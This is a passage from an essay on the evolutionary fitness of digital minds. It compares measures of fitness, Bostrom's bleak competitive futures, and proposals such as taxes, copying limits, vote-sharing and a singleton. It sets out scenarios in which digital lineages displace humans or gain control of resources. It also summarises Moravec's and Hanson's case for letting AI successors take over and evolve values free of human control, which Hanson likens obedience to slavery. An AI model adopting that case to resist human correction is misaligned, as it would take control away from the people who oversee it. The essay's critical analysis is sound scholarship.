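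Van Valen subtracts the energy an organism needs to maintain itself from its total energy use and equates fitness with what remains for growth and reproduction, which he calls expansive energy. He estimated that modern humans and a palm both devote about 2% of the energy they take in to expansion, which makes them about equally fit. By this measure, a digital lineage that uses 20 megawatts and has five left for training successors and starting new instances would be fitter than one that uses 100 megawatts but spends 98 of them serving its existing customers.

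Measuring energy use avoids most of the counting problem. A hundred fast copies and a thousand slow ones on the same machines use about the same power, and merging or splitting minds doesn't change the total unless it changes how much hardware is running. When an instance is paused, the energy it would have used is available for something else.

Van Valen had food-chain energy in mind, however, and digital minds run on electricity. They also need chips, money and legal permission, which resemble what he called surrogate resources. For example, a desert plant has more sunlight than it can use, so it competes for water, but only because water lets it use more of the sunlight. Money might likewise count as a surrogate resource for a digital mind, though it can also buy lawyers and influence, which are harder to measure in units of energy.

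Biologists who measure fitness by energy disagree about how to do it. Vermeij, Grosberg and Roopnarine (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, describe an "equal fitness paradigm", which defines fitness as the energetic equivalent of the offspring that survive in each generation and treats it as a constant. If fitness were constant, comparing it would never reveal a winner. Bownds (2025), in *Energetics and evolutionary fitness*, quotes a paragraph from their article in which they say the predictions depend on whether one thinks life is in a steady state or has expanded over its history. Van Valen assumed that whatever energy one organism gains, others lose. Computing capacity is still growing quickly, so one digital lineage can expand for now without another shrinking, though both may be taking electricity that people wanted.

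### Three lineages and a chicken

Different measures can rank the same lineages in different orders. Suppose there are three lineages. The part-timers are a million copies that each run for one hour a day and own nothing. The owners are a thousand copies that run continuously and control 30% of the world's capital. Both lineages are ten years old. The archive is a single mind that people have stored for a thousand years and never run.

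| | Part-timers | Owners | Archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1, stored |
| Running time per day | 1,000,000 hours | 24,000 hours | 0 |
| Share of capital | 0 | 30% | 0 |
| Time in existence | 10 years | 10 years | 1,000 years |

The part-timers have a thousand times as many copies as the owners, but only about 42 times as much running time. If the owners ran 50 times faster than the part-timers, they would have more subjective time. Either way, the owners control far more resources, and they may well own the machines that the part-timers run on. The archive has lasted longest, but its survival has depended entirely on whoever looked after it.

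Reproductive fitness concerns the successors a lineage can expect, and none of these figures measures that. The part-timers would have low fitness if their employer planned to replace them next year, while the archive might have very high fitness if a museum was about to release it to the public.

Farmed chickens resemble the part-timers. They outnumber humans several times over because people like eating them and their eggs. Domestication has been very successful for chickens by numbers, but farmers decide when the birds hatch, what they eat and when they die. Farmers usually kill those raised for meat within weeks. If people switched to another kind of meat, most of the chicken population could be gone within a year or so.

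Chickens also show that "controlling energy" can mean either consuming it or deciding how it is used. Farmers grow huge amounts of grain to feed chickens, but the chickens cannot direct any of it to another purpose. Similarly, a company's million instances of a digital mind might use several power stations' worth of electricity while control stays with whoever could turn the power off.

The right measure therefore depends on the question. An economist forecasting wages needs running time, adjusted for speed and skill, because this determines how much work digital minds can supply. Someone predicting which version of a model will be most common in five years needs growth rates and the likelihood that each version's copies will fail together. Persistence matters most for judging whether a lineage could come back after its last instance stops. Control of resources, together with the laws and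 force that protect it, is the best guide to who will make the decisions. A head count is most useful where each mind has a separate vote or claim.

### The best defence of fitness

A defender of fitness can argue that all the other measures depend on it. According to *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, Lotka argued in 1922 that organisms which harvest more energy can sustain greater numbers and more mass. Resources lead to successors, who gather more resources. A rich lineage that left no heirs would lose both its wealth and its influence.

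The defence is especially strong where digital minds can buy copies. A lineage that grows richer relative to the others, like the digital lineages that went from 1% of the total to half, can then spend its wealth on copies and gain in numbers whenever it chooses. In the very long run, a trait that wins power but slows its lineage's growth should become rare, provided that rival lineages remain free to compete.

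This makes a good case for long-run fitness, but not for rapid copying. Suppose the owners replace only nine in every ten of their copies each year. After about 66 years a single copy is left, and it may still own 30% of the capital, because one heir is enough to keep the property. Slow copiers can also outcompete faster ones, as the robust programs in Avida did at high mutation rates.

In human societies, a group can have low reproductive fitness and still be influential for a long time. Bostrom cites research from 2001 in which university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive fitness than women with less than seven years of education, but this is no reason to think that education makes people less influential. Influence can also spread by persuasion. Members of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement promise to have no children, which gives them a fitness of zero, but the movement can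 grow for as long as it finds recruits. A defender of fitness as the measure could say that both cases are temporary, or that the movement's recruits count as its offspring. Counting recruits is reasonable, but "reproduction" then covers almost any way of spreading.

The same danger affects the defence as a whole. If fitness means whatever leads to success over a long enough period, it's true by definition that the fittest minds prevail, and the claim can't help predict which minds those will be. The biologist J. M. Thoday proposed defining fitness as the probability of leaving descendants in the very distant future, and suggested 100 million years. Critics objected that nobody could estimate that probability. Sober accepts the objection for predictions but not for explanations of the past, where biologists can often see which trait replaced another without knowing how many offspring each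 organism had.

He also thinks there is often no need to choose between short-term and long-term fitness. One baby can be more likely than another to reach age 20 but less likely to reach 60. Likewise, a group of minds could have high fitness over its first 20 years and low fitness over the next thousand. The order matters more for minds than for babies, because a group in control during those 20 years could make the laws on who may copy themselves. If those laws held, its rivals' greater long-run fitness might never have any effect.

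## Whether the minds that prevail are the ones that should

Predicting that a kind of mind will spread doesn't answer the moral question of whether it deserves to. Bostrom illustrates this with a hypothetical new disease that kills every mammal. The pathogen would have proved fitter than the mammals, but the outcome would not be good. Few people would openly defend the idea that the fittest are entitled to the world's resources, but Bostrom suspects that some believe a version of it, perhaps in the form of respect for the natural order.

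Bostrom calls it Panglossian to trust evolution because of its record, and he gives two reasons for doubt. Evolution began with unconscious cells and has produced language, science and people who care about one another. First, that progress may have been luck, which we would find hard to notice. If life died out on 99.9% of planets before anyone intelligent evolved, everybody able to study their own history would live on the other 0.1% and would find a long record of success. Second, even if progress was almost inevitable until now, it happened in conditions that easy copying of minds would change.

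### Two futures to avoid

Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could go wrong while producing ever more complex and capable systems. In the first, uploads become "mindless outsourcers", who hire specialised modules to do more and more of their thinking. Modules that follow a common standard earn more because they can work with more partners. Uploads who insist on thinking for themselves may enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually there might be only modules and huge networks of modules, with nothing organised like a human mind.

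Such a society could be rich and inventive without containing anyone who benefits. Most people assume that a company has no experiences beyond those of its staff, and a network of modules might have no experiences at all. Bostrom grants that modules may work best in bundles about as complex as a human mind, for example if a language module has to be tailored to a particular mathematics module. He sees no strong reason to expect this, because the human design may be best only for minds made of neurons.

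In the second future, "all work and no fun", the minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. People enjoy jokes, friendship, sport and music because the tendencies behind them were useful to our ancestors. Those tendencies may not be useful to an upload whose rivals never take a break. The fittest life might be endless dull work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

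Bostrom would not count it against either future that its inhabitants ran on silicon. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle of "substrate non-discrimination", under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. Under a second principle, how such beings came into existence doesn't affect their moral status either. By these standards, a world of joyful uploads could be excellent, and a world of biological humans who did nothing but drudgery would be poor. But the principles don't determine which systems are conscious, and someone who believes that no program can be conscious will see every digital takeover as the first future.

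Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive as a way of showing off. Writing poetry could show that a mind has resources to spare, just as a peacock's burdensome tail shows that the bird is healthy. But much display in nature serves to attract mates, which copied minds don't need. Lenders already trust bank statements more than expensive watches, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. Some displays are also plain waste, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

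Bostrom doesn't predict either future. He argues only that nobody has good grounds for ruling them out.

### The case for letting successors take over

The roboticist Hans Moravec was much less troubled by displacement. He called intelligent machines our "mind children" and thought humans should help them and eventually make room for them. Parents pass on more than genes, so a machine that inherited human knowledge and continued human projects could be a descendant in the ways that matter most. Good parents don't feel defeated when their children surpass them. Our biological descendants in a million years will be very different from us in any case.

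Some people in the AI industry apparently hold a similar view. The Guardian's *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (2026) begins with a Silicon Valley dinner party where the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He said people could upload themselves instead, which is not yet possible.

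Moravec's comparison of machines to children depends on what the machines inherit from us. Uploads who remembered their human lives would fit it well. The mindless outsourcers would inherit our property and technology, but they might have no conscious experience, which would leave no one for us to be proud of. Children also don't normally need their parents to make room for them while the parents still want to live. And people choose to have children, whereas a few companies could create humanity's successors without asking everyone else.

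Hanson makes a different case in his recent paper *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He argues that the world's cultures have become less varied and face much weaker selection than they did centuries ago, while their norms drift faster. Harmful norms can therefore accumulate, and he counts falling fertility among the likely results. He expects a shrinking population to bring a long pause in innovation, and insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and the ultra-Orthodox Haredim, to replace today's dominant culture within a few centuries. He sees digital minds as a way out because their populations could grow quickly in a competitive economy, where poorly adapted cultures would soon lose ground.

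This would work only if digital minds were free to develop their own cultures, and Hanson argues that it is inconsistent to deny them that freedom. Parents teach their children, but the children grow up and change what they like, and after enough generations little of the ancestors' influence remains. Most people accept this, yet many want digital descendants to stay obedient and keep today's values forever, which to Hanson looks a lot like slavery. He also objects to dismissing poor digital lives as worthless, since nearly all humans lived close to subsistence until a few centuries ago.

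One of Hanson's readers replied that a prehistoric hunter-gatherer who saw the modern world would still recognise families, love and beauty, but would find nothing to value in a future of spotless, empty houses maintained by machines that cared only about cleaning. Hanson answered that the test is whether the minds may evolve their own culture, and that people already accept biological descendants with different values.

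Hanson's point about consistency is a good reply to anyone who wants digital minds to share every value that is popular today, but a weaker reply to someone who asks only that those minds be conscious and have lives worth living. Human cultures vary within limits set by biology. Almost every child can feel pain, affection and boredom, whatever the parents teach. Competition between digital minds could remove such feelings, and tolerating our grandchildren's opinions doesn't commit us to tolerating their loss.

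Calling a culture "adaptive" means only that it tends to last and spread. The plague did too, so being adaptive doesn't make a culture good. Hanson also needs to claim that a long decline would be worse than what replaced it. In an earlier post, *On Evolved Values*, he allows that people may decide they don't care much about winning the evolutionary game, but says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will become a declining fraction of future behaviour. One can accept that forecast and still think the losers had the better values.

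### When the successors flourish

Some people think displacing humans would be a terrible loss even if the successors were conscious and happy. Suppose a government evicts a family so that a happier family can have the house. The newcomers may gain more than the old family loses, but the old family has still been wronged. Living people have claims of their own, and they care about their particular homes, languages and relationships. Good things enjoyed by somebody else would not replace these.

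The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up part of this view in a line that Shulman and Bostrom quote: "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people." Taken strictly, it means that nobody has a duty to create flourishing digital minds, and that creating them would be wrong if it harmed people who already exist. Shulman and Bostrom object that the same rule would give us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. They find it more plausible to give living people some extra weight than to ignore everyone else.

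Whether displacement wrongs anyone depends largely on how it happens. If digital minds bid up the price of food until people starved, the comparison with eviction would fit. It would fit less well if people freely chose to upload or have fewer children, and the last biological humans lived comfortably. One could still be sad that humanity had ended, as people are when the last speaker of a language dies, but it would be harder to say who had been wronged.

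Digital minds might also have strong moral claims to resources that people need. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it would be hard during a shortage to justify giving it to the person. A simple utilitarian would give the digital minds everything and let humanity die out once people had stopped being useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar treats this as a reason not to create beings with such claims.

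Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. A utilitarian would find this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans would do well too, as long as the digital economy was large enough. If it made the world a million times richer, 0.01% would be a hundred times as much as all humans together own today.

The deal is attractive in advance, but the majority would have to keep to it for as long as humans wanted to live. One approach is to create mostly digital minds that want to honour it. An objection is that it is wrong to design somebody's loyalties before they exist, as many people would say of parents who used genetic engineering to make a child obedient. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a programmer has no natural default to fall back on and has to give a digital mind some preferences. This answers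 the objection to choosing preferences at all, but leaves open whether one may choose preferences that favour the person choosing.

### Can good values compete?

In Bostrom's two futures, agents with good values lose because acting on those values uses up their resources. Shulman questions whether good values must carry this disadvantage. He imagines two civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians need not lose, because they can expand just as single-mindedly at first and start creating happy lives once there is little left to claim.

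The Eudaimonians' self-replicating probes would have to carry an instruction to change their behaviour later. Shulman suggests that this might add one part in a billion to the stored data and slow the probes by one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind. Even so small a handicap would matter in an endless race, but this race has to end because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearer galaxies permanently out of reach.

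Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues more generally that anyone who cares about the distant future, whatever they want from it, has a reason to survive and gather resources now. So he expects selection to favour patience over selfishness. He thinks history is a poor guide because people are bad at long-term planning and can't reliably pass their values to their children. Digital minds could plan further ahead and pass on their values more reliably. Christiano has also discussed the idea that a group of humans with their own AI could copy any strategy a hostile AI might use to gain influence, if the group had similar resources.

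Patience can greatly increase a lineage's share of wealth. Suppose two lineages start with equal wealth and earn 25% a year. The first reinvests everything, and the second spends a fifth of its earnings on music, friendship and rest. After 50 years, the second owns 11.5% of their combined wealth, but it would own half if it had put off that spending until then.

But the delay is worthwhile only if the competition eventually eases. If each lineage has to keep putting everything it has into defending itself, it will never have time for music. Bostrom warns that eudaemonic agents might have to suppress their inclinations permanently to stay competitive.

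Their values also have to stay intact while they wait. An exact copy keeps its values, but a mind that spends centuries learning to beat Locusts might come to think like one. If consciousness makes minds less efficient, conscious minds would also have to go into storage while more efficient agents competed on their behalf, and trust those agents to wake them up and hand over the resources they had gained. Biological humans can't go into storage and need food and housing in the meantime, so they would have to live modestly on part of their capital and let trustworthy AI systems invest the rest.

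Even if selection does favour patience, patient people may want terrible things. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, criticises Christiano's argument with a standard model called the replicator equation:

dx_i/dt = x_i · (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is group i's share of the population, f_i is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows as long as it spreads faster than average. In one of Crawford's examples, people with good long-term values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5. Fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, while everybody else spreads at 1. The group with good values initially grows to just over 20%, but as the fanatics multiply, they push the average above 1.5, and the group with good values then shrinks.

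Crawford doesn't expect any group of fanatics to keep such a lead forever. He thinks nobody can say with confidence which values will spread fastest over a very long time or carry the most influence per person. Careful people may cooperate better and make fewer mistakes. They may also hesitate to take drastic steps because they know their plans could go wrong, while fanatics seize power.

Shulman's argument is most convincing in the setting he chose, where the colonists copy their values exactly and the territory is empty. It is less reassuring for people who compete with AI systems for jobs, land and electricity this century. But it shows that good values need not be a serious handicap if those who hold them can safely wait.

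### Taxes, copying limits and votes

People could also change the competition so that agents with good values are at less of a disadvantage. Bostrom prefers this to preventing harmful types from arising, which he thinks can't work on its own. Even copies that start out identical change as they learn, grow and combine modules. Some people alive today would probably give up leisure and copy themselves without limit if they could. To rule out every dangerous change, a government might have to ban personal experimentation and social reform. Bostrom thinks the resulting "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself.

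A ban on outsourcing would be costly because outsourcing is often the most productive way to work. Bostrom would rather tax it and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Suppose (the figures are invented) that eudaemonic agents hold a tenth of all wealth, and that their wealth grows by 20% a year while the outsourcers' grows by 25%. Without the tax, the ratio of eudaemonic agents' wealth to outsourcers' wealth halves about every 17 years. If the outsourcers pay 0.5% of their wealth each year to the eudaemonic agents, both groups' wealth grows by 24.5% and the ratio stops falling. If the eudaemonic agents held half of all wealth, the payment would have to be 2.5%. Protecting a small group is therefore cheap, at least while the larger group accepts the tax.

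Bostrom gives three reasons why voluntary spending might not sustain eudaemonic lives without a tax, even if people value them. The richer outsourcers could steal from the others or lobby for unfair laws. Some eudaemonic agents would change their minds over the centuries, and more might leave than join. And a million people may all want such lives to exist in the distant future, while each spends their money on something else because one contribution makes so little difference.

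The tax office would also need to know who qualifies. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, so a subsidy for conscious minds would reward any system that imitated consciousness well, and selection would improve the imitation over time. It might be safer to subsidise known cases, such as biological humans and accurate uploads of them, though this would exclude any other conscious digital minds.

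Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate all agents that aren't eudaemonic. Robots that feel nothing could own property and still leave eudaemonic agents better off if they added enough to total wealth. But once all the land and energy have owners, any more that the robots acquire leaves someone else with less.

Limits on copying digital minds would protect wages and keep any guaranteed minimum income affordable. Giving money only where it did the most good would hardly help humans, since the amount that supports one person for a day might support a digital mind for a year. Shulman and Bostrom ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely step in, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond that covered each child's needs or by issuing a limited number of permits. Shulman and Bostrom think similar rules for digital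 minds could be fair, because we would accept such rules for ourselves.

Elections pose the same problem. In a town of 1,000 voters, an upload who made 1,000 copies of herself the day before an election could decide the result. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that she might have to share her one vote with them. The rule seems fair on election day, but after 20 years the copies may have different jobs, friends and opinions, and each would still have about a thousandth of a vote. The town could give copies a full vote after a waiting period, but a patient faction would then make its copies early, so the town would probably need to limit copying too.

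### Alliances and a single world authority

If taxes and laws failed, there might be a general struggle for resources. Bostrom doubts that it would be a simple war between eudaemonic agents and the rest. Unlike plants or animals, these competitors could form alliances, and advanced minds might be able to prove that their commitments were permanent. Some eudaemonic agents could join the eventual winners while those winners still needed recruits, and be safe from then on. Those who joined the losing side might not survive, and the fighting could destroy a great deal. An agent with nothing to offer might find no allies, which is a concern for humans who no longer did useful work.

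The winning alliance would in effect be a singleton, so Bostrom asks why the world shouldn't create one without the war. He argues that no lesser power could control evolution for long. A country that gave up output to protect eudaemonic agents would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would start again between countries. Governments that foresaw this might drop their protections early.

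Wilbin's account of a podcast interview from August 2025 describes a similar pressure on governments. Once AI can do all work more cheaply than people, citizens become a burden to the state and can influence it only through activism. Democracies that try to keep some human rights may then be at a disadvantage against governments that restrict them.

How fast a country would fall behind depends on what its protections cost. In the tax example, the country where eudaemonic agents hold a tenth of all wealth grows by 24.5% a year, and a rival without any grows by 25%. If the two start equal, the first takes about 170 years to fall to half the size of the second, or about 34 years if eudaemonic agents hold half the wealth. Outsourcers who moved abroad to avoid the tax would shorten both periods. So Bostrom has a strong argument about the very long run, but modest protections might last for generations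 without a singleton, particularly if the largest economies agreed on similar rules.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a shared moral code that people everywhere enforced, so it need not be a dictatorship. A singleton could leave most of life alone and allow experiments, stepping in only when one became dangerous. But he warns that creating one could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. People could no longer escape by fleeing to a neighbouring country, and a digital dictator with backups might never die.

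The struggle to create a singleton might also favour the wrong people, since those most willing to break rules have an advantage in seizing power. Even well-meaning founders could be mistaken. Crawford notes that people who control advanced AI might give it values they would reject after further thought. A stable world authority founded in 1700 could easily have protected slavery.

Bostrom's promise of room for experiment is hard to reconcile with his requirement that no internal challenge to the singleton's constitution can arise. Someone would have to decide whether a new religion, political party or kind of mind was a harmless experiment or a threat, and the people in power would be tempted to count their critics as threats. A constitution that citizens could legally amend would be less secure against the outsourcers, but it would let them correct the founders' mistakes.

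Bostrom himself says that even if only a singleton could ultimately prevent disaster, which policies make sense now is a separate question. Countries could start with narrower agreements, for instance on how many votes a family of copies may cast or who may release self-copying AI. Some governments would cheat and some rules would turn out badly, but other governments could still change course.
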